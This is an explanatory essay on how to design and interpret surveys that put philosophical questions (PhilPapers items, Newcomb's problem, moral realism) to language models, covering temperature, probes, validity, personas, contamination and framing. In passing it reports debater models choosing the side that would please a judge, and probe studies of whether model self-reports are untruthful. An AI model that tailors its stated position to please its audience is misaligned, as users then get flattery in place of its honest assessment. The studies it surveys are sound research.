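# Surveying Language Models on Philosophical Questions: Study Design and Validity

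## What a survey of language models measures

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how texts tend to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Researchers and hobbyists ask many of these models philosophical questions, such as whether humans have free will, whether there are moral facts, or whether a machine could be conscious. Some reuse the PhilPapers Survey, a questionnaire for professional philosophers. Others show the model an argument and ask how good it is. The result is usually a table of models and positions. Some readers take it to show what a chatbot tends to say, while others take it to show what the machine thinks. What readers can conclude from the table depends partly on how the answers were produced.

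### How a model produces an answer

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), a good model given "New Orleans is in" assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The pick is usually a random draw, called sampling, so the same question can get different answers in two fresh conversations.

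A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model's raw score for token *i* is *z*ᵢ, the probability of drawing it at temperature *T* is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*. Suppose a model can reply only "realism" or "anti-realism", each a single token, with probabilities of 70% and 30% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 84% and 16%. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of "realism" approaches 100%. A study of this model at temperature 0 would therefore find only realist answers, while a study of the same model at temperature 1 would find a 70–30 split.

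Researchers can recover the split by sampling many answers or, where the developer exposes the probabilities, by reading them directly. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave each model each questionnaire item 30 times at temperature 1. For the seven models with readable probabilities, the two methods gave almost identical scores (a mean correlation of .999). Reading the probabilities directly works for a rating from 1 to 5 but not for a free-form paragraph, because the probability of "leans realist" is spread over countless possible wordings.

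The answer also depends on the system prompt, which is text that a developer or researcher places before the conversation to set the model's role and rules. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) used the system prompt to tell each model what it was and restrict it to "Yes" or "No", then measured the probability of "Yes". For one part of the study, they changed the prompt to require "Yes" to every question, or "No" to every question, in order to pull the outputs away from the correct answers.

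Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in books, web pages, code and forum threads, and developers adjust it slightly each time to make the actual next token more likely. This produces a base model. If a prompt asks whether moral realism is true, a base model continues it with text that might plausibly follow, such as a student essay, another exam question or a forum argument. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant with a set manner and rules. In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and training shifts the model towards the higher-rated answers. The model's answers thus come to reflect people's preferences about how an assistant should handle contested questions. A carefully balanced answer on moral realism may owe more to these preferences than to the philosophical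 texts the model trained on.

Many models also write a reasoning trace before the answer, which is text that reads as if someone were working the question out. The model produces the trace token by token, as it does the answer, but the answer then depends on the trace as well as the question, so turning the trace off can change the answer. Kaiser and Enderby ran the models that can write traces both with and without them. One of these, GPT-OSS, has no setting to turn the trace off, so they filled in the trace themselves. It takes separate experiments to find out whether a trace shows how the model actually reached its answer.

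### One question, two kinds of study

A survey item is a question with its answer options, and one might read "Meta-ethics: moral realism or moral anti-realism?" Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. In a forced-choice format, the model must pick one of the listed options. In an open-ended format, it replies in its own words, and a grader (a person or another model) then assigns the reply to a category. Either way, the study records a position.

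In a study of argument evaluation the researcher supplies the reasoning:

> Informed and careful people have disagreed about moral questions for centuries. If there were moral facts, informed and careful people would agree about them by now. So there are no moral facts.

The researcher then asks whether the conclusion follows, or how strongly the premises support it. The conclusion does follow, since it must be true if both premises are. A realist can accept this and still reject the second premise, because self-interest also prevents people from agreeing on many factual matters. A high rating for the argument therefore doesn't show that a model favors anti-realism. If a model calls the argument invalid while giving realist answers elsewhere, it has made a logical mistake that the survey item could not have revealed. The main advantage of the second design is that there is an agreed answer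 on whether the argument is valid, even though there is none on moral realism.

### Four claims

Let P stand for "moral realism is true", and suppose a model picks realism on the item. Its answers might serve as support for any of four claims:

1. The model tends to output P in this setting.
2. The model tends to output P across wordings and settings.
3. The model has a belief-like internal state that P.
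4. P is true.

The order reflects how much a study has to add to the answers themselves, not a chain of implications. P could be true even if every model denied it, and a model could internally represent P as true while a system prompt made it deny P.

To show that a model tends to answer a certain way in one setting, a researcher needs only to repeat the question and record the exact prompt, the model version, the temperature and whether a reasoning trace was on. Many published tables support only this kind of claim.

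A researcher who claims that a model has a tendency across wordings and settings has to vary both. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) collected 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked each of four models every question five times and took its most common answer as its stance. Then they paraphrased the questions and discarded every one on which any model changed its stance, which left 145. Since one model's change was enough to remove a question, the average model could have changed its stance on as few as 13% of the questions or as many as 52%. On the remaining questions, when the same models had to choose which side to defend before a judge with a described personality, they tended to choose the side that would suit the judge. This doesn't flatly contradict the measured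 stances, because choosing a side to argue is not the same as stating a view. But Carro and colleagues call those stances "prior beliefs", when they had shown only that the stances were consistent under repetition and paraphrase.

On most accounts of belief, a claim about what a model believes needs evidence beyond its answers. That evidence usually comes from a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an output) to detect, for example, whether the model treats a statement as true.

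Models' answers are very weak evidence about whether P is true. Hardly anyone would think otherwise about moral realism, where a reader told that 25 models favour it would still want the arguments. The mistake is much easier to make when the question concerns the model's own nature, because the answer then looks like testimony. A person's report of pain is evidence of pain because pain normally causes the report. But a model may output "I am not conscious" because post-training taught it to give that answer, in which case it would do so whether or not the answer was true. "I am conscious" is no better as evidence, because the sentence is common in human text and the model may be reproducing it.

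Kaiser and Enderby mostly keep the two matters apart. They put about 50 questions on consciousness to models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters, and found that the models attributed consciousness to humans and denied it of themselves. Three kinds of probe gave no clear sign that the denials were untruthful. They then call this evidence against sentience in such systems, and here the argument needs another premise, namely that a sentient model of this kind would tend to represent itself as sentient. Nothing in the study tests that premise. (The authors describe their findings as preliminary.)

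### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before language models, with traits such as intelligence that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what its users say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models with a focus on construct validity. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were meant to measure, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

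Bean and colleagues divide validity into several kinds, and a survey item on moral realism does well on some and badly on others. It has face validity because it looks like a question about moral realism. Content validity, which means covering every important aspect of the subject, is harder to achieve in one line because realism involves claims about whether moral statements can be true, whether any are, and whether their truth depends on human attitudes. Convergent validity would require the item's results to agree with other measures of the same stance, and discriminant validity would require that they not reflect something else, such as a habit of choosing the first option. Predictive validity would require that a model that picks "realism" also write like a realist when a user asks whether slavery was wrong before anyone thought so.

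A study by Contreras gives reason to doubt that the last link holds automatically. He wrote 300 items about things that language models do, such as hedging or refusing harmless requests, and gave them to 25 models. The self-descriptions were highly reliable, meaning that they stayed much the same when repeated and that answers to related items were consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, was at least .93 on every scale). He then collected 2,500 open-ended responses from the same models and had 151 people rate a sample of them. Across the models, self-descriptions and human ratings correlated at .09 on average (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18). The human ratings were more than noise, since they agreed with those of grader models at .51. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly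 more guarded than average. With only 25 models, the figure for any single trait is uncertain, but the overall result makes it hard to treat a stable questionnaire profile as a description of behaviour.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, offer part of an explanation. They compared eight open models' answers to human questionnaires about values with the probabilities the same models gave to prewritten replies to real user queries. Two versions of one questionnaire ranked a model's values similarly (an average rank correlation of .74), but the correlation between questionnaire and replies was only about .3. They found that questionnaire items contain words that reveal what the item measures, and that the models' answers became less consistent when the items were rewritten to be less obvious. An item that names moral realism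 states outright what it measures. Both studies concern traits and values rather than philosophical positions, so it is a guess, though I think a fair one, that philosophical items need the same check.

### Belief-like states

Herrmann and Levinstein reject some critics' argument that a language model cannot believe anything because all it does is predict sequences. They say this confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system succeeds. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helps them reproduce. A model might likewise represent which sentences are true because that helps it predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model does this, and they propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal representation belief-like.

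- Accuracy: the representation should mark true statements as true where the model ought to know, such as "Paris is the capital of France".
- Coherence: it should respect logic and survive rephrasing. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should come out alike, and the negation of either should come out opposite.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the representation should work across subjects, for cities as well as for the sizes of numbers.
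- Use: the representation should help to determine the output. Suppose a researcher alters the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that they mark the sentence as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, it was using the representation.

The accuracy condition is difficult to check on philosophical questions because the test requires statements whose truth is settled. Herrmann and Levinstein name "humans have free will" among the statements that cannot go into the test set. Training a probe on settled facts and then applying it to moral realism does not solve the problem, because settled truths also tend to be accepted by scientists and easy to verify online. A probe that tracked expert acceptance would pass every test on capital cities, but on moral realism its output would reflect the opinions of philosophers. An earlier result from Herrmann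 and Levinstein gives some support to this concern. They tested probes that had over 80% accuracy on common facts, and accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the statements included negations.

Coherence is easier to test on open questions. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should not be confident both that it is and that it is not. The same check works for moral realism and its denial. Passing it shows little by itself, because a representation of "most Westerners believe this" can be just as coherent as one of "this is true". Use is harder to test than coherence. It is clear what a model should do differently if it stops representing umbrellas as useful, but much less clear what should change if it stops representing moral realism as true. Kaiser and Enderby, who apply the four conditions to their own probes, count use as satisfied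 partly because one probe's readings stayed stable when they told the models to give false answers. This suggests that the probe reads something other than the coming output, but it does not show that the model relies on what the probe reads.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes an interpretational view, on which a system has a belief if treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. On this view, a broad enough pattern of behaviour could support attributing beliefs to a model without probing its internals. But the paper also holds that models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of humans or animals, so the pattern would have to be very broad.

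### Whose view is it?

Another objection is that a language model may have no single view to find. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author who can write many characters. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly talk to. On this account, the Assistant has beliefs in roughly the way a character in a novel does, and the model need not share them. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is.

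*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) suggests that a chatbot is better understood as a set of possible characters than as a single one. If so, a 70–30 split on moral realism could come from one undecided character, or from a realist who appears in 70 out of 100 conversations and an anti-realist who appears in the other 30. Repeating the question cannot distinguish these possibilities, but follow-up questions within each conversation might, if the later answers are consistent with the first.

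Experiments can partly show how deeply a model takes on a role. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) had models play historical figures and used probes to take internal readings on statements that the figure would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as the view in Darwin's time that an aether transmits light. System prompts changed what the models said but left the internal readings largely unchanged. On Llama 3.3 70B, training on 300 in-character answers per figure moved the readings by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. More thorough character training moved them by 0.12, and the model then stood by the false statements 62% of the time when challenged, compared with 14% after the lighter training. The paper cautions that the probes may track something close to belief,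 such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

The Assistant is the product of extensive training, so its stances may go deeper than a role that a prompt assigns for one conversation. But the experiment concerned matters of fact, on which the model had a settled representation that the role left unchanged. On a philosophical question such as moral realism, it may have no such representation.

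The philosopher David Freeborn, who put the PhilPapers questions to a range of models, accepts much of the objection. In Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* he warns against calling the answers beliefs, because models often play a role and may change their answers under pressure in conversation. He replies that we can still learn something from the surveys about the stances models express in the settings where most people use them. That seems right, because if millions of people ask the same assistant about ethics, its usual answer matters whether or not the assistant believes it.

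However, the reply justifies measuring the assistant only as users find it, with its ordinary system prompt and room to answer at length. A forced one-word choice departs well away from those conditions. So does the prompt in *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, an informal comparison of five models. That prompt asked each model how it would answer the questions "if you had opinions on them", which invited the model to play a part.

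## Putting the philosophers' questionnaire to models

That five-model comparison took its questions from the PhilPapers Survey, as many such studies do. The questions are short and come with answer options, and researchers can compare a model's answers with those of 1,785 philosophers. But David Bourget and David Chalmers, who ran the survey, wrote it for people who already knew the debates and gave them many ways to avoid taking a side.

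### The 2020 survey

Bourget and Chalmers ran a survey of 30 questions in 2009 and another of 100 questions in October and November 2020. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists all 100. Every participant got the same 40 main questions, on subjects such as free will, God and the nature of truth. Each of the other 60 went to a random sixth of the participants, who could choose to answer more of them. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers who either taught in an English-speaking country or had published in English, and 23% completed the survey. The questions had to work as multiple choice and be familiar to at least half of the invited philosophers, and none came from non-Western traditions.

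A typical item reads "Free will: compatibilism, no free will, or libertarianism?" Compatibilists think that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Libertarians about free will think that free will and determinism are incompatible and that people have free will. Respondents could "accept" an option or "lean toward" it, judge each option separately (accepting one and leaning against another, for example), or write in their own view. They could also decline in several ways. One philosopher's record on PhilPeople's *My Survey Responses* includes the answers "Agnostic/undecided", "There is no fact of the matter" and "Insufficiently familiar with the issue".

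The published percentages combine "accept" and "lean toward", so the 62% who favour moral realism include people who only lean that way. The percentages also exclude anyone who skipped the question or ticked "insufficiently familiar". For Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two, that leaves about 1,070 of the 1,785 respondents. A researcher who makes a model choose is therefore comparing it with only the 60% or so of philosophers whose answers were counted.

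### What the models answered

The earliest attempt, *What does AI believe in?* (December 2022), is now mainly of historical interest. It reports the answers of four OpenAI models, the largest of them a version of GPT-3, to the 30 questions from 2009. The prompt had the form "Which stance about free will is more persuasive", followed by the options. When a model did not choose, the author asked which stance was "more rationally justified". The largest model, text-davinci-003, gave the philosophers' answer on 53% of the questions. The paper also reports 90% agreement, but this counts a match whenever the model or the philosophers had no definite answer, so a model that never gave a definite answer would score 100%.

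*How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, which appeared in January 2025, reports one set of answers to the 40 main questions from each of five models: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2. By then, models readily gave definite answers, at least when the prompt invited them to imagine having opinions. The table shows the items the author commented on. Physicalism is the view that the mind is wholly physical, and in the trolley problem, switching a runaway trolley to a side track kills one person instead of five.

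| Item | Philosophers, 2020 | Five models, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Free will | compatibilism 59% | all compatibilism |
| Meta-ethics | moral realism 62% | all moral realism |
| Mind | physicalism 52% | all physicalism |
| Trolley problem | switch 63% | all switch |
| Newcomb's problem | two boxes 39%, one box 31% | four one box, Gemini two boxes |

On the first four items, the models' unanimous answer is also the philosophers' most common one. Five philosophers picked at random would rarely agree like this (all five would be physicalists about 4% of the time). But five models would agree every time if each had learned which position is most favoured in the literature and answered with it.

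Most of the models answer Newcomb's problem differently from the philosophers. A predictor that has almost always been right about people's choices offers you two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, people who take only the opaque box receive *p* × $1,000,000 on average, while people who take both receive $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000. One-boxers therefore do better on average whenever *p* is above 0.5005, and at 99% accuracy they average $990,000 against $11,000. Two-boxers reply that the million is already either in the box or not, and either way taking both boxes gets you an extra $1,000. The two sides disagree about whether to judge a choice by what it is evidence for (evidential decision theory) or only by what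 it causes (causal decision theory).

For an online dashboard from 2026, the author gave each model the survey five times at the default temperature. The strongest models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, took one box every time. Every model also accepted a priori knowledge (knowledge that does not rest on experience) in every run, compared with 73% of philosophers. When asked whether there is a "hard problem" of explaining why brain processes come with experience, the models answered yes 90% of the time, compared with 62% of philosophers. Five runs is a small sample, though. A model that takes one box only 55% of the time would do so in all five runs about one time in twenty.

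The two comparisons also have different results for GPT-4o. In the footbridge case, you can stop the trolley from killing five people only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. GPT-4o answered "push" in January 2025, but on the dashboard no model, including GPT-4o, would push in any run. The cause could be the prompt, an update to GPT-4o, or chance. We can't tell which from the earlier comparison because it has only one answer from GPT-4o.

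David Freeborn's study also used the 2020 questions and found, according to Northeastern University, that most models "often agree with each other, even when the philosophers tend to disagree". He had expected more difference between models such as Claude and Grok, given how their developers market them. The models tended to favour vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat. This differs less from the philosophers' views than it may sound, since about 45% of them chose vegetarianism or veganism and 48% chose omnivorism. The models' answers also resembled clusters of views that Freeborn associates with effective altruism and Bayesian rationalism. One-boxing has many defenders in online rationalist writing, so the training text is one possible source of the Newcomb result, though nobody has shown this.

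Whether models really agree more than philosophers depends on what the researcher records. Suppose that each of five models answers "moral realism" 62% of the time, exactly the philosophers' proportion. If the researcher keeps only each model's most common answer, all five become realists and the disagreement disappears from the table. Repeated sampling would show it again. The dashboard's result on a priori knowledge does survive this check, because the models agreed in every single run. On such items Freeborn's claim looks right. (How many independent witnesses several similar models amount to is another matter.)

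### Three things a prompt can ask for

The prompts behind these results do not all request the same thing. Here are three that a researcher might use for moral realism:

- "Is moral realism true? Give your own view."
- "If you had opinions about moral realism, what would they be?"
- "Would the philosopher J. L. Mackie have accepted moral realism?"

When asked for its own view, an assistant will often give a balanced summary of the positions instead of choosing one. That is a real finding about the assistant, but it leaves the study without a position to record. Adding "if you had opinions" to the question produces an answer, but leaves it unclear whose opinions the model should suppose. It might answer as a typical academic philosopher or as a well-read member of the public, and the answer "moral realism" would look the same in both cases. A study that uses this wording should at least ask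 the same models the question without it, and report how many refused to choose and whether the rest gave a different answer.

The right answer to the question about Mackie is "no". He held that all moral claims are false because there are no moral facts to make them true, so a model that answers correctly has shown that it can report Mackie's view, but its answer is not evidence of its own stance. The same goes for "What would most philosophers say?" The GPT-3 study's wording differs from both because it concerns persuasiveness, and a stance can be persuasive without being true. An atheist could consistently say that most audiences find theism more persuasive.

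### Simulated philosophers

Some researchers use the third kind of prompt on a large scale, hoping that models could stand in for human survey respondents, who are slow and expensive to recruit. This design's main advantage is that researchers can check the answers against those of real people.

In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) had seven models answer as 277 philosophers who had posted their survey answers on public profiles. The researchers told each model that it was a professional philosopher at a given university, with a given doctorate, specialisms and interests, and asked for its stance on each of the 100 questions. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a version of the small open model Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers had fine-tuned on philosophers' answers.

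The models' imitations of philosophers varied less in their answers than the philosophers themselves did. Shi and Haupt scored answers from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept". The variance on an average question was 0.062 among the philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 among the models' imitations of them. On ten questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every philosopher it imitated.

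Part of this shortfall follows from the study's design. Shi and Haupt ran the models at temperature 0, which hides any split in a model's answers. Even a model that predicted the split within a group of philosophers exactly would give them all the majority view. A profile that lists a doctorate and some specialisms also doesn't determine a philosopher's views on many questions, so an excellent forecaster would give many people the same best guess. Shi and Haupt leave the effect of temperature to future work, and I would want that result before calling the whole shortfall a failure to represent disagreement.

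Temperature does not so easily explain their other main finding, that the models tied views to specialisms far too tightly. In the full 2020 survey, the strongest correlation between a background trait and a view was .29. For GPT-5.1 it was .93, between specialising in the philosophy of biology and holding the biological view of personal identity, on which a person is an organism and survives as long as the organism does. Only 19% of all philosophers in the survey hold that view, and the survey found no significant tendency for philosophers of biology to hold it, so a good forecaster would not assign it to nearly all of them. The model seems to have matched the word "biology" to the word "biological". The 277 included fewer than five philosophers of biology, so this comparison rests mainly on the full survey. Where a strong link does exist, GPT-5.1 reproduced it. About 78% of specialists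 in the philosophy of religion are theists, and GPT-5.1 made its imitations of them theists too.

Answers to different questions were also more closely correlated in the models' imitations than among the philosophers. Philosophers who are physicalists tend to be atheists (a correlation of about .52), but most pairs of views are only loosely related. Shi and Haupt used principal component analysis, which finds a few underlying dimensions along which answers vary together. Six dimensions accounted for 22% of the variation among philosophers and 28% to 34% among the models' imitations. The pattern of correlations between views also matched the human pattern only weakly, with a correlation of .16 for the best model. Shi and Haupt acknowledge that missing data weakens this comparison, since 81% of the answers in the philosophers' profiles were blank, far more than in the models'.

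Their further training of Llama brought the overall strength of the correlations much closer to the human level, but it also made the model assign the same answer to all 277 philosophers on 15 questions. A researcher who checked only the correlations would have missed this problem and judged the training a success.

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, reached a more favourable verdict with an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo. They used an existing survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science had rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. The statements concerned scientific realism, roughly the view that successful science describes the world as it really is, including things nobody can see. They had the model answer as each of the 535 respondents in turn. For a physicist, the prompt gave the field, the years of research, and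 whether the work was theoretical or experimental, basic or applied. For a philosopher, it gave the position the person had reported in the debate, such as structural realism, which holds that science gets the mathematical structure of the world right but not necessarily the things in it.

The average ratings of humans and imitations differed by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera conclude that the populations hold similar views on average. But similar averages can hide different distributions. If half the physicists rate a statement 10 and half rate it 90, a model that always answers 50 matches their mean exactly. The actual mismatch was milder. The humans' ratings were often spread evenly over the scale or piled up near one end, while the model's clustered in a bell curve, with standard deviations 12 to 15 points smaller. The imitations were also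 more consistent than the humans, since they were less likely to endorse both realist statements and statements opposed to realism.

In *Simulated Coherence, Absent Minds*, a critique that has not been peer reviewed, Sienicki and Sienicki (2025) warn of "confirmation through construction". If researchers tell a model which camp it belongs to and then find that it answers like a member of that camp, they have recovered what they put in. This is a good objection to the results for philosophers, where Pizzochero and Dellaferrera themselves call the resemblance less surprising. But they point out that the physicists' prompts contained no philosophical position, and the match was just as close. That answers the objection for the physicists, though the model may still have ignored the details of each profile and produced the ratings of a generic physicist. Running the same statements with no profile,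 or with the profiles shuffled among the participants, would show how much the individual details contribute.

### Items the models have already read

The survey's questions and results are publicly available online, so most models have probably been trained on them. The survey's website lists the results for each question, and *PhilPapers Survey 2020*, a dataset on the sharing site Hugging Face, provides the survey in machine-readable form. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test material in a model's training data. Contamination inflates scores on a mathematics test, but in an opinion survey, which has no score, it may lead a model to give the philosophers' majority view because its training data identified that view as the majority's.

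A researcher can test for this by asking the model, with web search off, what percentage of respondents chose each option. Someone who knows philosophy can guess that most philosophers are atheists, so the test needs figures that are hard to guess. For example, on aesthetic value, 43.5% chose "objective" and 40.6% chose "subjective". On the footbridge case, 22% would push and another 22% gave some other answer. Including a few questions that were never in the survey also helps, because a model that gives precise percentages for those is making them up.

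Accurate recall shows that the model has absorbed the survey results. Poor recall is weaker evidence that it hasn't, since a model could have learned that realism is popular without being able to produce the figure of 62.1%. Neither outcome shows whether the results influenced the model's stated positions. To investigate that, the researcher can ask the model which answer is most common among philosophers on each item and, in separate conversations, ask for its own answer. If the two answers match on almost every item, copying is a serious possibility. Newcomb's problem is a useful test because more philosophers take two boxes than one. A model that knows this and still takes one box is not copying the survey, although it may be repeating something else it has read.

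New items avoid published results altogether. The organisers' discussion document, *PhilPapers Survey 2020 (2020)*, refers to a longer list of candidate questions, and those that never reached the final survey have no percentages to remember. A model may still have read the debates behind them. A researcher can also keep the structure of a known problem and change everything on the surface:

> A museum gives every visitor a sealed envelope, and you may take a £20 voucher as well. Last night a program predicted whether you would take the voucher. It put £2,000 in your envelope if it predicted you would leave the voucher, and nothing if it predicted you would take it. The program was right about 95 of the last 100 visitors. Do you take the voucher?

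This is Newcomb's problem without the boxes or the name. If a model takes one box in the original but takes the voucher here, recognising the problem probably influenced its answer to the original. Other differences, such as the smaller sums, could also explain the change, so it is better to test several such versions than one.

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also protected their comparison by using a model released before the human survey came out, so the model could not have memorised the human ratings. With a current model, a researcher would have to put new questions to philosophers after the model's training had ended. That takes more work than downloading old answers, but it is the cleanest way to compare the model with philosophers.

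### Items the models misunderstand

The survey's wording is terse. "Zombies: inconceivable, conceivable but not metaphysically possible, or metaphysically possible?" makes sense only to someone who knows that a philosophical zombie is an imagined being physically identical to a person but without consciousness. In the GPT-3 study, text-davinci-003 first picked "metaphysically possible" as the more persuasive stance. The author concluded that the model had taken the question to be about ordinary zombies and added the word "philosophical". The answer changed to "inconceivable". Without the reworded question, the table would have listed the first answer as a position in the philosophy of mind.

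Newer models are much less likely to misunderstand the word "zombie", but they can make subtler mistakes that don't show when they only pick an answer. In the five-model comparison, Gemini 1.5 explained its two-boxing by saying that one-boxers assume the prediction causally influences the outcome. But both sides agree that it does, since the prediction determines what is in the opaque box. Two-boxers deny that the choice influences the prediction. Gemini chose the two-boxers' answer but misstated their reason, and only its explanation revealed the mistake.

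The remedy is to pair each attitude question, on which experts disagree, with competence questions that have right answers. For Newcomb's problem, these might be:

- If the predictor is right 90% of the time, how much do people who take one box receive on average? ($900,000.)
- Can your choice now change what is in the opaque box? (No.)
- Which choice does causal decision theory recommend? (Both boxes.)

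For free will, a researcher could ask whether a compatibilist has to believe that determinism is true. The answer is no, because compatibilism says only that free will is possible even if determinism is true. Each of these questions should have its own conversation, separate from the attitude question. Otherwise, working through the payoffs in Newcomb's problem might push the model towards taking one box.

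In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues built a dataset on this plan for Newcomb-like problems, with some questions that have uncontroversial answers and others on which decision theorists disagree. Models that did better on the first kind tended to lean more towards evidential decision theory, which implies taking one box. This fits the dashboard's result for its strongest models. But the more capable models also differ from the weaker ones in their training text and post-training, and many philosophers who understand the problem take both boxes, so understanding the problem may not be what leads models to one-box.

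When a model fails a competence check, it is better to drop only its answers to the items it misunderstood, and to report competence scores for every model. Dropping failing models entirely would leave mostly the largest models, from a handful of developers, and could make models in general look more unanimous than they are. The PhilPapers percentages are calculated in much the same way, since a philosopher who ticks "insufficiently familiar" on Newcomb's problem is still counted in the results on free will.

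## Wording, answer format and option order

Even when a model understands an item, its answer can change if the researcher reorders the options or asks whether it agrees with a statement instead of asking it to choose between options. If the content of the question is unchanged, the change in answers is a framing effect. People show framing effects too, and survey researchers have long balanced them out by varying the questionnaire. The same approach works on models, but the effects differ so much between models that researchers have to measure them in each study.

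### Statements, questions and paraphrases

A researcher can present moral realism as a statement to agree or disagree with ("There are objective moral facts"), as a yes-no question, or as a choice between realism and anti-realism. The statement mentions only one side, so a model that tends to agree with statements, a habit psychologists call acquiescence, will look like a realist. To detect this, the researcher can also present the negation, "There are no objective moral facts", in a separate conversation. If the model agrees with both, at least one answer does not reflect a stance on moral facts. Naming both positions avoids this problem, but one has to come first, and the order may affect the answer.

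Much smaller changes can also affect a model's answers. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The study tried ten versions of the opening question, asking for the model's "opinion", its "view", its "thoughts" and so on. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Across the ten versions it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions, and the small open model Mistral 7B did so on 14. Both models stayed on the libertarian left, but a change of wording could move them further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test.

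Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reported more favourable results. They generated about 8,000 questions, including translations, on more than 300 topics, and compared each model's answers across paraphrases and related questions. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were at least as consistent as the 165 human participants.

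Part of the conflict comes from the choice of models, since Röttger and colleagues ran their paraphrases only on GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter model. The measures of consistency also differ. Röttger and colleagues counted a proposition as inconsistent if any two of its ten versions produced opposite answers. They used temperature 0, so a shift from 52% to 48% agreement would appear as a complete reversal. Moore and colleagues averaged the distances between probability distributions, so the same shift would hardly affect their score. Their measure also favours models over people, because each human answer counted as 0% or 100% while a model's could fall anywhere between.

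A model's consistency also depends on the topic. On Moore and colleagues' scale, 0 is perfect consistency and about .46 is a complete flip between two answers. Llama 3 scored 0 on questions about women's rights and about .4 on questions about euthanasia. Philosophy survey questions are probably more like the euthanasia questions, since researchers choose topics on which informed people disagree.

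Neither kind of consistency rules out acquiescence, a preference for answering "yes". A paraphrase doesn't change what "yes" means, so a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score for paraphrases. It would also look consistent on uncontroversial American topics, where "yes" meant support in 94% of the English questions, compared with 65% on controversial ones. Acquiescence could therefore explain some of the gap between the two kinds of topic.

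(Changing "you" to "language models" is not a paraphrase in this sense, because it changes what the question is about.)

### Forced choice and open-ended answers

When Röttger and colleagues showed ten models the Political Compass options without requiring them to choose one, four never gave a valid answer. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 stressed that the model could not have an opinion and 63 argued for both sides. Ten of the twelve earlier studies that used the test had avoided this by making the models choose. Röttger and colleagues tried several ways of doing so, including adding "or I will lose my job" to the prompt, and which ones worked varied widely between models.

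Röttger and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write texts such as blog posts and opinion pieces that took a clear stance on each proposition. On about a third of the propositions, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in the open-ended one, and no proposition showed the reverse. Random instability would have produced changes in both directions, so the result suggests a general tendency to agree in the multiple-choice format or to disagree in the open-ended one. Röttger and colleagues report that the open-ended answers were more right-leaning and more libertarian, but if the propositions lean left and authoritarian, such a tendency could produce this shift without any change in politics.

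More recent models take a position more readily when prompted to. *The AIs seem like EAs*, an informal test from May 2026, asked models which jobs are morally best and typically got what its author calls "a conventional hem and haw". When the prompt added "People disagree, but pick an answer using your best judgment", all ten configurations gave concrete recommendations, many of which resembled the advice of the effective altruism movement. The resemblance was weaker when the author's mother asked in her own words what the models would do with money to give away, partly because she used free versions and partly because of her wording. The author added a caveat that the results were more sensitive to the prompt than he had thought.

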